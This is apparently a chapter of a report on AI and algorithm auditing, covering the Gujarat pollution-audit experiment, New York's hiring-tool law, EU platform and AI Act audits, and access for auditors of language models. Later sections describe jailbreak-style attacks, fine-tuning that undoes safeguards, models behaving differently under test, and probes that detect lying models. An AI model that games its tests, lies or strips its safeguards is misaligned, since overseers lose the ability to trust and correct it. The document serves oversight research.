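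Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Almost all the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected serious punishment.

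Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot tell how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests the payment helped. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money, or passed some back to the plant, and still invented the readings.

### What carries over to AI

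The conflict of interest in the Gujarat experiment is the problem that applies most readily to AI. An AI company that chooses its auditor can also prefer a lenient one, and the auditor knows it. The experiment also shows the risk of relying on accreditation and rotation, because Gujarat had both and its auditors still submitted false readings.

There are several ways to choose and pay an auditor:

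| Who chooses and who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company does both | Company accounts, HireVue | An auditor with bad news may lose the client |
| The regulator does both | Nursing homes in the United States | Government agencies have few people who can audit AI |
| An outside body assigns the auditor and a central fund pays | The Gujarat experiment | Somebody has to finance the fund and check the auditors |
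| The auditor picks the target and raises the money | ProPublica, The Markup | The company can refuse access |

*Outsider Oversight* favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their central fund. For AI, a government could collect a levy from developers, so that they pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

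Auditors' work would be harder to check in AI than in pollution control. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a second auditor could recalculate the shares of men and women a hiring program selects, the sort of figure New York City's law on hiring tools requires. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company has considered the right risks. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to report only what they expected other auditors to find.

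Random assignment also works best when auditors are plentiful and interchangeable. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and each visit took about a day. An AI auditor might need weeks to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, although longer assignments would give auditors and clients more time to become friendly.

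The largest difference was in enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, whereas 75% of respondents to the 2022 survey said AI audits had little or no regulation. If no regulator is prepared to act, central payment might give the public more honest reports without making AI systems less harmful.

### Audit washing

Critics worry that companies will use weak audits to look trustworthy. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, advertised that its software was 100% accurate for every demographic group according to a method it attributed to the ACLU. The company was facing legal action at the time over how it had collected its photographs of faces, which the accuracy figure, even if correct, did not address.

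In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits spread through British institutions in the 1980s and 1990s without much evidence that they worked, partly because they were reassuring. Auditors often examined an organisation's internal controls instead of its actual work, and organisations learned to make themselves easy to audit. An AI company could similarly keep perfect minutes of its safety meetings and still release a dangerous product.

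In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that poorly defined AI audits could give false assurance and lend respectability to harmful systems. They wanted policymakers to settle who conducts an audit, what it covers, what it is for and which standards apply.

*Outsider Oversight* gives the critics much the same reply, that the result depends on the rules. If a company picks and pays the auditor, limits the scope and can ignore the findings, a third-party audit may be no better than one the company does itself. Precise questions also help. It is harder to give a vague answer when an auditor asks whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of housing law than when the auditor asks whether it is biased. The Gujarat experiment strongly supports this reply. Audits there had become almost meaningless, but the same firms reported more truthfully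 when the rules changed, and two years of different incentives largely fixed the problem.

Better rules do not answer the objection that an audit can make people forget to ask whether a system should exist. Ojewale and colleagues note that internal audits may rule out remedies such as abolishing the system. For example, an auditor could establish that software for analysing job applicants' faces works equally well for men and women without anyone asking whether a face reveals anything about how well someone will do a job. Auditors can investigate that question if it is within their scope, but it is up to legislators and courts to decide whether employers should be allowed to use such software at all.

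Who writes the rules also matters. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how established audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping a market whose form is not yet fixed. These businesses will presumably prefer audits they can sell in large numbers, which may not be the ones most likely to uncover harm.

Auditors disagreed about how closely the law should define their work. In the 2022 survey, 47% of respondents wanted the law to spell out what an audit involves and 53% preferred general standards. O'Sullivan feared that requiring audits without defining them would attract disreputable firms selling worthless audits. O'Neil worried that legislators would define audits too narrowly, so that companies would have to check only what the law mentioned.

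## Laws require audits of ordinary algorithms, 2021 to 2026

New York City's law on hiring tools, passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it tested both worries. The European Union then required yearly audits of the largest online platforms. It also passed rules for checking AI systems with risky uses such as hiring, but has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

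### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Since 5 July 2023 they have had three duties:

- They must hire an independent auditor to examine the tool for bias every year.
- They must post a summary of the latest results on their website.
- They must tell candidates that they will use the tool and what it assesses.

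Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires one. The law places all the duties on the employer, although a vendor usually built the tool and holds much of the data an auditor needs. The city has authority over employers within the city but not over software companies elsewhere.

A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off score therefore needs an audit, while another that rents the same program does not if its managers give the score no more weight than the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

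The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 men and 30 of 240 women. The selection rates are 40/200 = 0.20 and 30/240 = 0.125, so the women's impact ratio is 0.125/0.20 = 0.625. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. This can mislead when an employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very unequal shares in the top tenth.

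A ratio of 0.625 is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Federal discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

### Few published audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit. Most of the sampled employers recruit Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

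A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It has an audit and sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
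- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer with no public audit may be breaking the law or may not use a covered tool, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly complied, but they cannot calculate what share of covered employers did so. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice may have changed more for applicants there than an audit would have.

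Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool.

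### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The results differ partly because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53%. Gerchick's group also had a larger and later sample.

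Readers can learn little about an employer from many of these numbers. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analysis. Auditors can also use invented "test data" when there is too little real data. One audit used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, so its results could not show how the tool treats real people.

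A more common problem is that many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason. It also allows them to omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which were often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

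Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *u* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

*s*/(*n* + *u*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *u*)/(*n* + *u*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had selected 42 of the 240 women, a rate of 0.175. With the men's rate still at 0.20, the women's ratio would be a comfortable 0.875. If another 60 applicants did not state their sex, the women's rate could range from 42/300 = 0.14 to 102/300 = 0.34, and the ratio from 0.70 to 1.70.

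On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick's group could check might really be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. If those applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, which comes close to what critics mean by audit washing.

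Pooling results across jobs can hide discrimination even when the data are good. For example, a tool might screen 100 white and 100 Black applicants for each of two jobs. If it selects 50 white and 35 Black applicants for the first job, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.70. If it selects 50 of each for the second, the pooled rates are 85/200 and 100/200, and their ratio of 0.85 hides the disparity in the first job.

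Something similar happened at pymetrics, whose earlier audit had examined seven of its models. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the company's algorithms had screened between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

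These records show that an auditor could follow the city's rules on pooling and still miss differences within individual jobs that federal guidelines are meant to catch. They predate the enforcement of Local Law 144, so they do not show that any audit under it was wrong. The researchers' contract gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto their work, though they had to keep certain company information confidential.

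An audit can also miss disparities that arise between one stage of hiring and the next. *Applied and Filtered*, an August 2026 study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no significant difference overall. But it found five disparities at individual stages, including a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries. The study argues that an audit under the New York law would have cleared the system, though an auditor who examined a shortlisting tool might have found that disparity, because the law covers the tool's own selections. The auditor would not have had to separate jobs by salary or follow applicants through the other stages.

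O'Neil and O'Sullivan were both right to worry about New York's rules. The rules are too narrow because they leave out age and disability, and too loose because auditors can choose data that have little to do with the employer.

### Enforcement in New York

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and job applicants cannot sue under it. The department waited mainly for complaints, which was a poor way to find violations because applicants seldom know whether an employer uses a covered tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by early 2024.

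In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's AI hiring law was enforced from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". Reviewers called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

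The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where the companies had posted the results. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

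The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point offers little reassurance, because the review covered only 32 companies that had published something and left out employers that had published nothing. The point about resources suggests that the department had the power to look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law didn't give it that power, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

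Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They wrote for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department promised to handle complaints better, check that employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

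Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

Local Law 144 has mainly supplied one part of accountability, an account, and only from employers that accept that the law covers them. It makes the employer, not the vendor, answerable for having an audit. The department can fine an employer for a missing audit or notice, but not for a bad result, because the law sets no standard for results. A woman whom a tool rejected unfairly might find the tool's impact ratio on the employer's website, but she would have to bring a discrimination case under another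 law to get any remedy.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations. It has extra rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, so a large platform cannot decide for itself that the rules do not cover it, as a New York employer can. Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as risks to elections or children.

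Under Article 37, each service must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes that the service must do so "at its own expense". The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, and recommends changes if the opinion is not fully positive. The company then has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations or to justify not doing so. It must send the documents to the regulators and publish them, though it can remove confidential information from the public version.

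This duty to reply addresses the auditors' most common complaint in the 2022 survey, that companies ignored their recommendations. The Act also includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. They cannot have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, they cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and their fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the rules that produced so many false readings.

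Nineteen companies published the first round of audits at the end of 2024. The second followed in late November and early December 2025, with the exception of Temu and XNXX, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG (2026), one of the big accountancy firms, compared the opinions:

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
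| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The platforms may have improved, but these percentages would also rise if auditors became more lenient or if platforms replaced strict auditors. In the second round, KPMG found recurring problems with terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports. Auditors issued more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others.

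X, formerly Twitter, replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after one round. FTI had been more critical than other platforms' auditors and had given unfavourable opinions on some duties that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X changed firms instead of working towards FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and one case does not prove a pattern. Still, the Act permitted the change, and other auditors will have noticed that a critical firm lost its client.

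Platforms also have some influence over the standard they are audited against. The Act's duties are often broad, such as to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, so someone has to decide which measures are enough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. Publishing these benchmarks lets outsiders dispute them, but an auditor who applies a platform's own benchmark may find full compliance with a weak interpretation of the law.

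There is little evidence that the audits have made platforms safer. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined audits of the rules on recommender systems, the profiling of children, and advertising based on sensitive data, say that little is known about how effective the audits are. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, from a European network of pro-democracy groups, compared the platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found no meaningful change in how they described and dealt with threats to elections and public debate. These reports are separate from the audits, but auditors are supposed to check the duties behind them, and a year of auditing had not visibly improved the reports.

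The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its barriers to researchers seeking data. The Commission opened that case in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit under the Act, so the audits cannot have prompted it.

The Digital Services Act comes much closer than Local Law 144 to supplying every part of accountability. It requires a named company to give a yearly account to a regulator that can question and punish it. The standard for judging companies is the weakest of the legal parts, because the duties are vague enough for platforms to help define compliance. Letting platforms choose their auditors also makes the account less trustworthy.

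### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. It treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits and some kinds of biometric identification. The second is AI in products, such as lifts, that already need safety approval from an outside body.

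Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show that it meets the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. This is a conformity assessment. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| High-risk system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
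| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside safety approval | Usually the outside body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

The vendor of a hiring program would therefore carry out a first-party audit. It would check its own quality-management system, compare its technical documents with the Act's requirements and confirm that it developed the program as those documents describe. It would then sign a declaration that the program complies. The vendor must keep the documents for ten years in case the authorities ask for them, but it does not have to send them to an independent auditor.

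Where the Act requires an outside check, the provider normally goes to a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved. A notified body can see the training data and run its own tests. If these are not enough, it can demand access to the model, including its parameters, which amounts to white-box access. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. The provider can usually choose its notified body, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one in platform audits. If the police or immigration authorities intend to use a biometric system, however, a public regulator does the check.

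The Act gives vendors of hiring tools less discretion to decide that the law does not apply than New York gives employers. A provider can normally argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, as long as it records its reasons. But a provider cannot make this argument if the system profiles people, which a program that scores applicants on their personal characteristics almost certainly does.

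These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products a year later. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes how an amending law set the present dates when it came into force less than a week before the first deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. That is a sensible reason for delay, since a provider can hardly check its own system without an agreed way to measure compliance.

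On paper, the AI Act's main contribution is a standard, which Local Law 144 lacks. The Act also names the provider as an actor, gives national regulators the power to demand documents, and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by large companies. Article 86 would let a rejected job applicant ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision. But for most listed uses, the provider both writes the account and judges it, and a regulator may never read it. Hiring vendors do not have to write an account until December 2027.

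## General-purpose models change what is audited and how much must be seen, 2022 to 2026

An auditor of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, so she can compare the rates at which it selects men and women and look up the law on hiring. A large language model has no fixed use. One company may build a job applicant screener with it, another may build a legal assistant, and a hospital may build a tool that answers doctors' questions. This became an urgent problem for auditors after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and it attracted over 100 million users in about two months.

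*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) explained why existing audit methods would miss much of what could go wrong. Some audits check whether a system serves its purpose, but the provider of a language model does not know in advance what people will use it for. Others measure a system's effects, which for language models arise in products that other companies build. Compliance audits need a standard, but rules for one sector offer little guidance on a model used in dozens of sectors. Models can also have abilities that their developers did not expect.

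The models also keep changing after release, and so do the documents that companies connect to them. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a regulator's findings may be out of date within a week.

### Governance, model and application

One option would be to ignore the model and audit only the products. Mökander and colleagues reject this because the provider controls things that no product developer can put right, such as the choice of training text. They propose audits at three layers:

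| Layer | What auditors examine | Access they need | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what | Staff, premises, documents and training data | The provider's directors, with selected evidence for regulators and product developers |
| Model | Performance, reliability with unusual inputs, leaks of training data, and truthfulness | The model's parameters and training data | The provider and product developers |
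| Application | Whether the use is legal and one the provider intended, and how the product affects people before and after launch | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | The public, at least in summary |

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring assistant on another company's language model, and the assistant ranks women too low. A governance auditor would ask how the model's provider collected its training text, who was supposed to check it for bias, and whether the licence allows use in hiring. A model auditor could look for stereotypes in the text and in the model's answers, but could not say whether the model discriminates unlawfully, because that depends on the job and the country.

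An application auditor could compare how the assistant treats men's and women's CVs, and check whether the vendor had allowed for the weaknesses the model auditor had reported. These findings would then go back to the provider, and the next governance audit would check whether the provider had a procedure for using them. This would make it harder for the vendor to blame the model or for the provider to blame the vendor.

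Mökander and colleagues' scheme leaves out governance audits of product developers because there are too many developers. So in this example, nobody would examine how the vendor's managers decided that a language model should rank job applicants.

Some of the measurements are also weak. One test of truthfulness has 817 questions from 38 fields, but a model that does well on it may still mislead people in a specialised field.

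Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors at every layer, working closely with the provider, but concede that people may doubt these auditors' independence. They list private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations as possible auditors, but do not choose among them. That is a large omission, because in the Gujarat pollution experiment the same audit firms produced far more honest reports when someone other than the plant chose and paid them. The provider also remains free to ignore the auditors' recommendations.

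### Scrutiny by outsiders

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) sets out six requirements for "external scrutiny", which includes audits, attempts to break a model and academic research. The requirements form the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise.

A searching attitude means looking for problems that nobody has listed. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and an AI developer could similarly prepare a model for a standard test. Anderljung and colleagues propose having several teams compete to find dangerous behaviour and rewarding those that succeed. They think the people doing this work may resemble scientists more than auditors.

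For independence, a developer would have to give up some control over four decisions:

- who examines the model and how much they earn
- which questions they ask and which methods they use
- how much they can see
- who receives the results

Even an honest, well-funded auditor achieves little if the developer can deny her access to the relevant model or stop her from telling a regulator what she found.

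The resources auditors need include time. OpenAI spent six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny for similar models, with more for riskier ones. Making scrutiny proportional to risk is harder, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it has been tested. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators start with a prediction based on earlier models and adjust the level of scrutiny as results come in. Scrutiny would begin before training, to help decide whether to train the model at all, and continue after release, when it might lead to a recall.

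Anderljung and colleagues say that reliable information is far from sufficient for good governance, and they do not specify who would order the recall. Anderljung later helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal for auditing whole companies.

### What testing from outside can miss

Until 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly seen only inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them study and modify the model itself. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's code, documents, training data and internal test results. (Other writers often count training data as part of white-box access.)

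Like Kroll and colleagues, they start from the fact that nobody can try every input. An auditor who finds no harmful answers may have asked the wrong questions. White-box access helps her in several ways:

- **Stronger attacks.** With the weights, she can calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to push the model towards a forbidden answer. Without them, she has to search by trial and error.
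- **Evidence of absence.** Suppose she wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. She could compare many conversations. But if nothing in the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, she has better evidence that it does not adapt.
- **Hidden abilities.** A developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request without removing the underlying knowledge. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo such safeguards, so auditors need to retrain the model to learn what a thief could do with it.

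Methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Black-box auditors also have some ways to work around their limited access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on openly available models and then tried on the closed ones.

Outside-the-box access matters most for accountability because documents can show why a developer chose certain data, which risks its own staff had found, and what managers did about them.

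In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works however the system is built, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since a minimum may be too little for a demanding audit. Cen and Alur also think the results reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is true only if the developer gives the auditor real answers and the model behaves normally during the test.

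### Developers' objections

Developers resist deeper access because they want to protect trade secrets, personal data and the models themselves. If someone steals or leaks a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back, and criminals can strip out the safeguards. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that people have used even ordinary access to extract training data and work out characteristics of a model.

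In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Three kinds of protection against leaks have been proposed. An interface could let auditors run almost any analysis on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could punish auditors who disclose secrets or have conflicts of interest, as in finance.

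These measures largely address the fear of stolen weights, but researchers do not yet know how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor cannot forget a training method she has read about. Casper and colleagues reply that employees know the same secrets and that rivals regularly try to hire them. This is a good reply, but it will not persuade a developer with no legal duty to let auditors in. Access still depended heavily on the developer in 2026, when outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI could not query the main model involved.

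### Permission to test, and somewhere to report

Anyone with an account can do some testing, but the company may suspend the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research.

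One of these researchers was an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Longpre and co-authors kept most other cases confidential to protect the people involved, and relied on informal discussions with colleagues. Their evidence therefore shows that the problem was real, but not how common it was.

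Researchers drafted two promises for companies to make. Under a "legal safe harbour", a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, which usually require keeping a flaw confidential for about 90 days. Under a "technical safe harbour", the company would try not to penalise these testers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did.

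The company should not be the only judge of whether research is done in good faith, because it could decide that an embarrassing study was malicious. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power for themselves. Longpre and colleagues suggest distinguishing researchers from criminals by having universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to cover research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal. However, no company can promise that the state will not prosecute, and producing certain images is a crime in some countries even as part of a test.

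Researchers also need to know where to report what they find. Security researchers warn the vendor before they publish, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending this practice to flaws in machine-learning models that are not security holes.

AI companies have been slow to adopt such a process. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Vendors that did address AI usually accepted reports of technical attacks, such as copying a model through its answers (in scope 90% of the time). They seldom accepted reports that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards (27%) or that a model had made things up (17%). Yet most of the public incidents in the study concerned the safety of a system's content. A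 vendor's policy might therefore not cover a complaint from someone harmed by its chatbot.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. A researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. With advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the team built a single form that can send one report to several developers and public databases. The form should save researchers a good deal of work, but it does not oblige any recipient to fix the flaw.

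### An experiment on access, data and compute

Most arguments about access rested on examples until November 2026, when Goyal, Cen and Ho published an experiment on how much an audit improves if the auditor sees more of the model, collects more data or uses more computing power. Cen had also co-written the defence of black-box access as a minimum.

The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers and then tested it on new ones. They varied its access in steps. The probe first received only the model's output, then the raw scores or probabilities behind that output, and then the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. The number of queries or replies represented data, and the size of the probe represented computing power.

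| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | How large is the gap between two groups in the model's average output? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input as the answer to this one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
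| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The researchers ran every combination 64 times, with different random choices.

For fairness, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was moderately large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see outputs but is limited mainly by how few she has.

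A simple calculation shows why. If a model recommends a share *p*₁ of men and *p*₂ of women, and an auditor tests *n* applicants from each group, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in her estimate of the gap) is:

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

Suppose the true rates for two groups are 0.6 and 0.5. With 50 applicants per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.24/50 + 0.25/50), or about 0.10, which is as large as the gap. The auditor could easily find no gap, or one twice as large as the real one. With 5,000 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and she could hardly miss the gap.

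Access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. The researchers simulated a developer who replaces the model's answer with its answer to a similar input, chosen to reverse the result but look plausible. They scored the probe by how often it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

With only the final answer, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, although this includes runs with very little data. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

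The test on lies used replies from an existing collection in which researchers had told language models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, access to a single hidden layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

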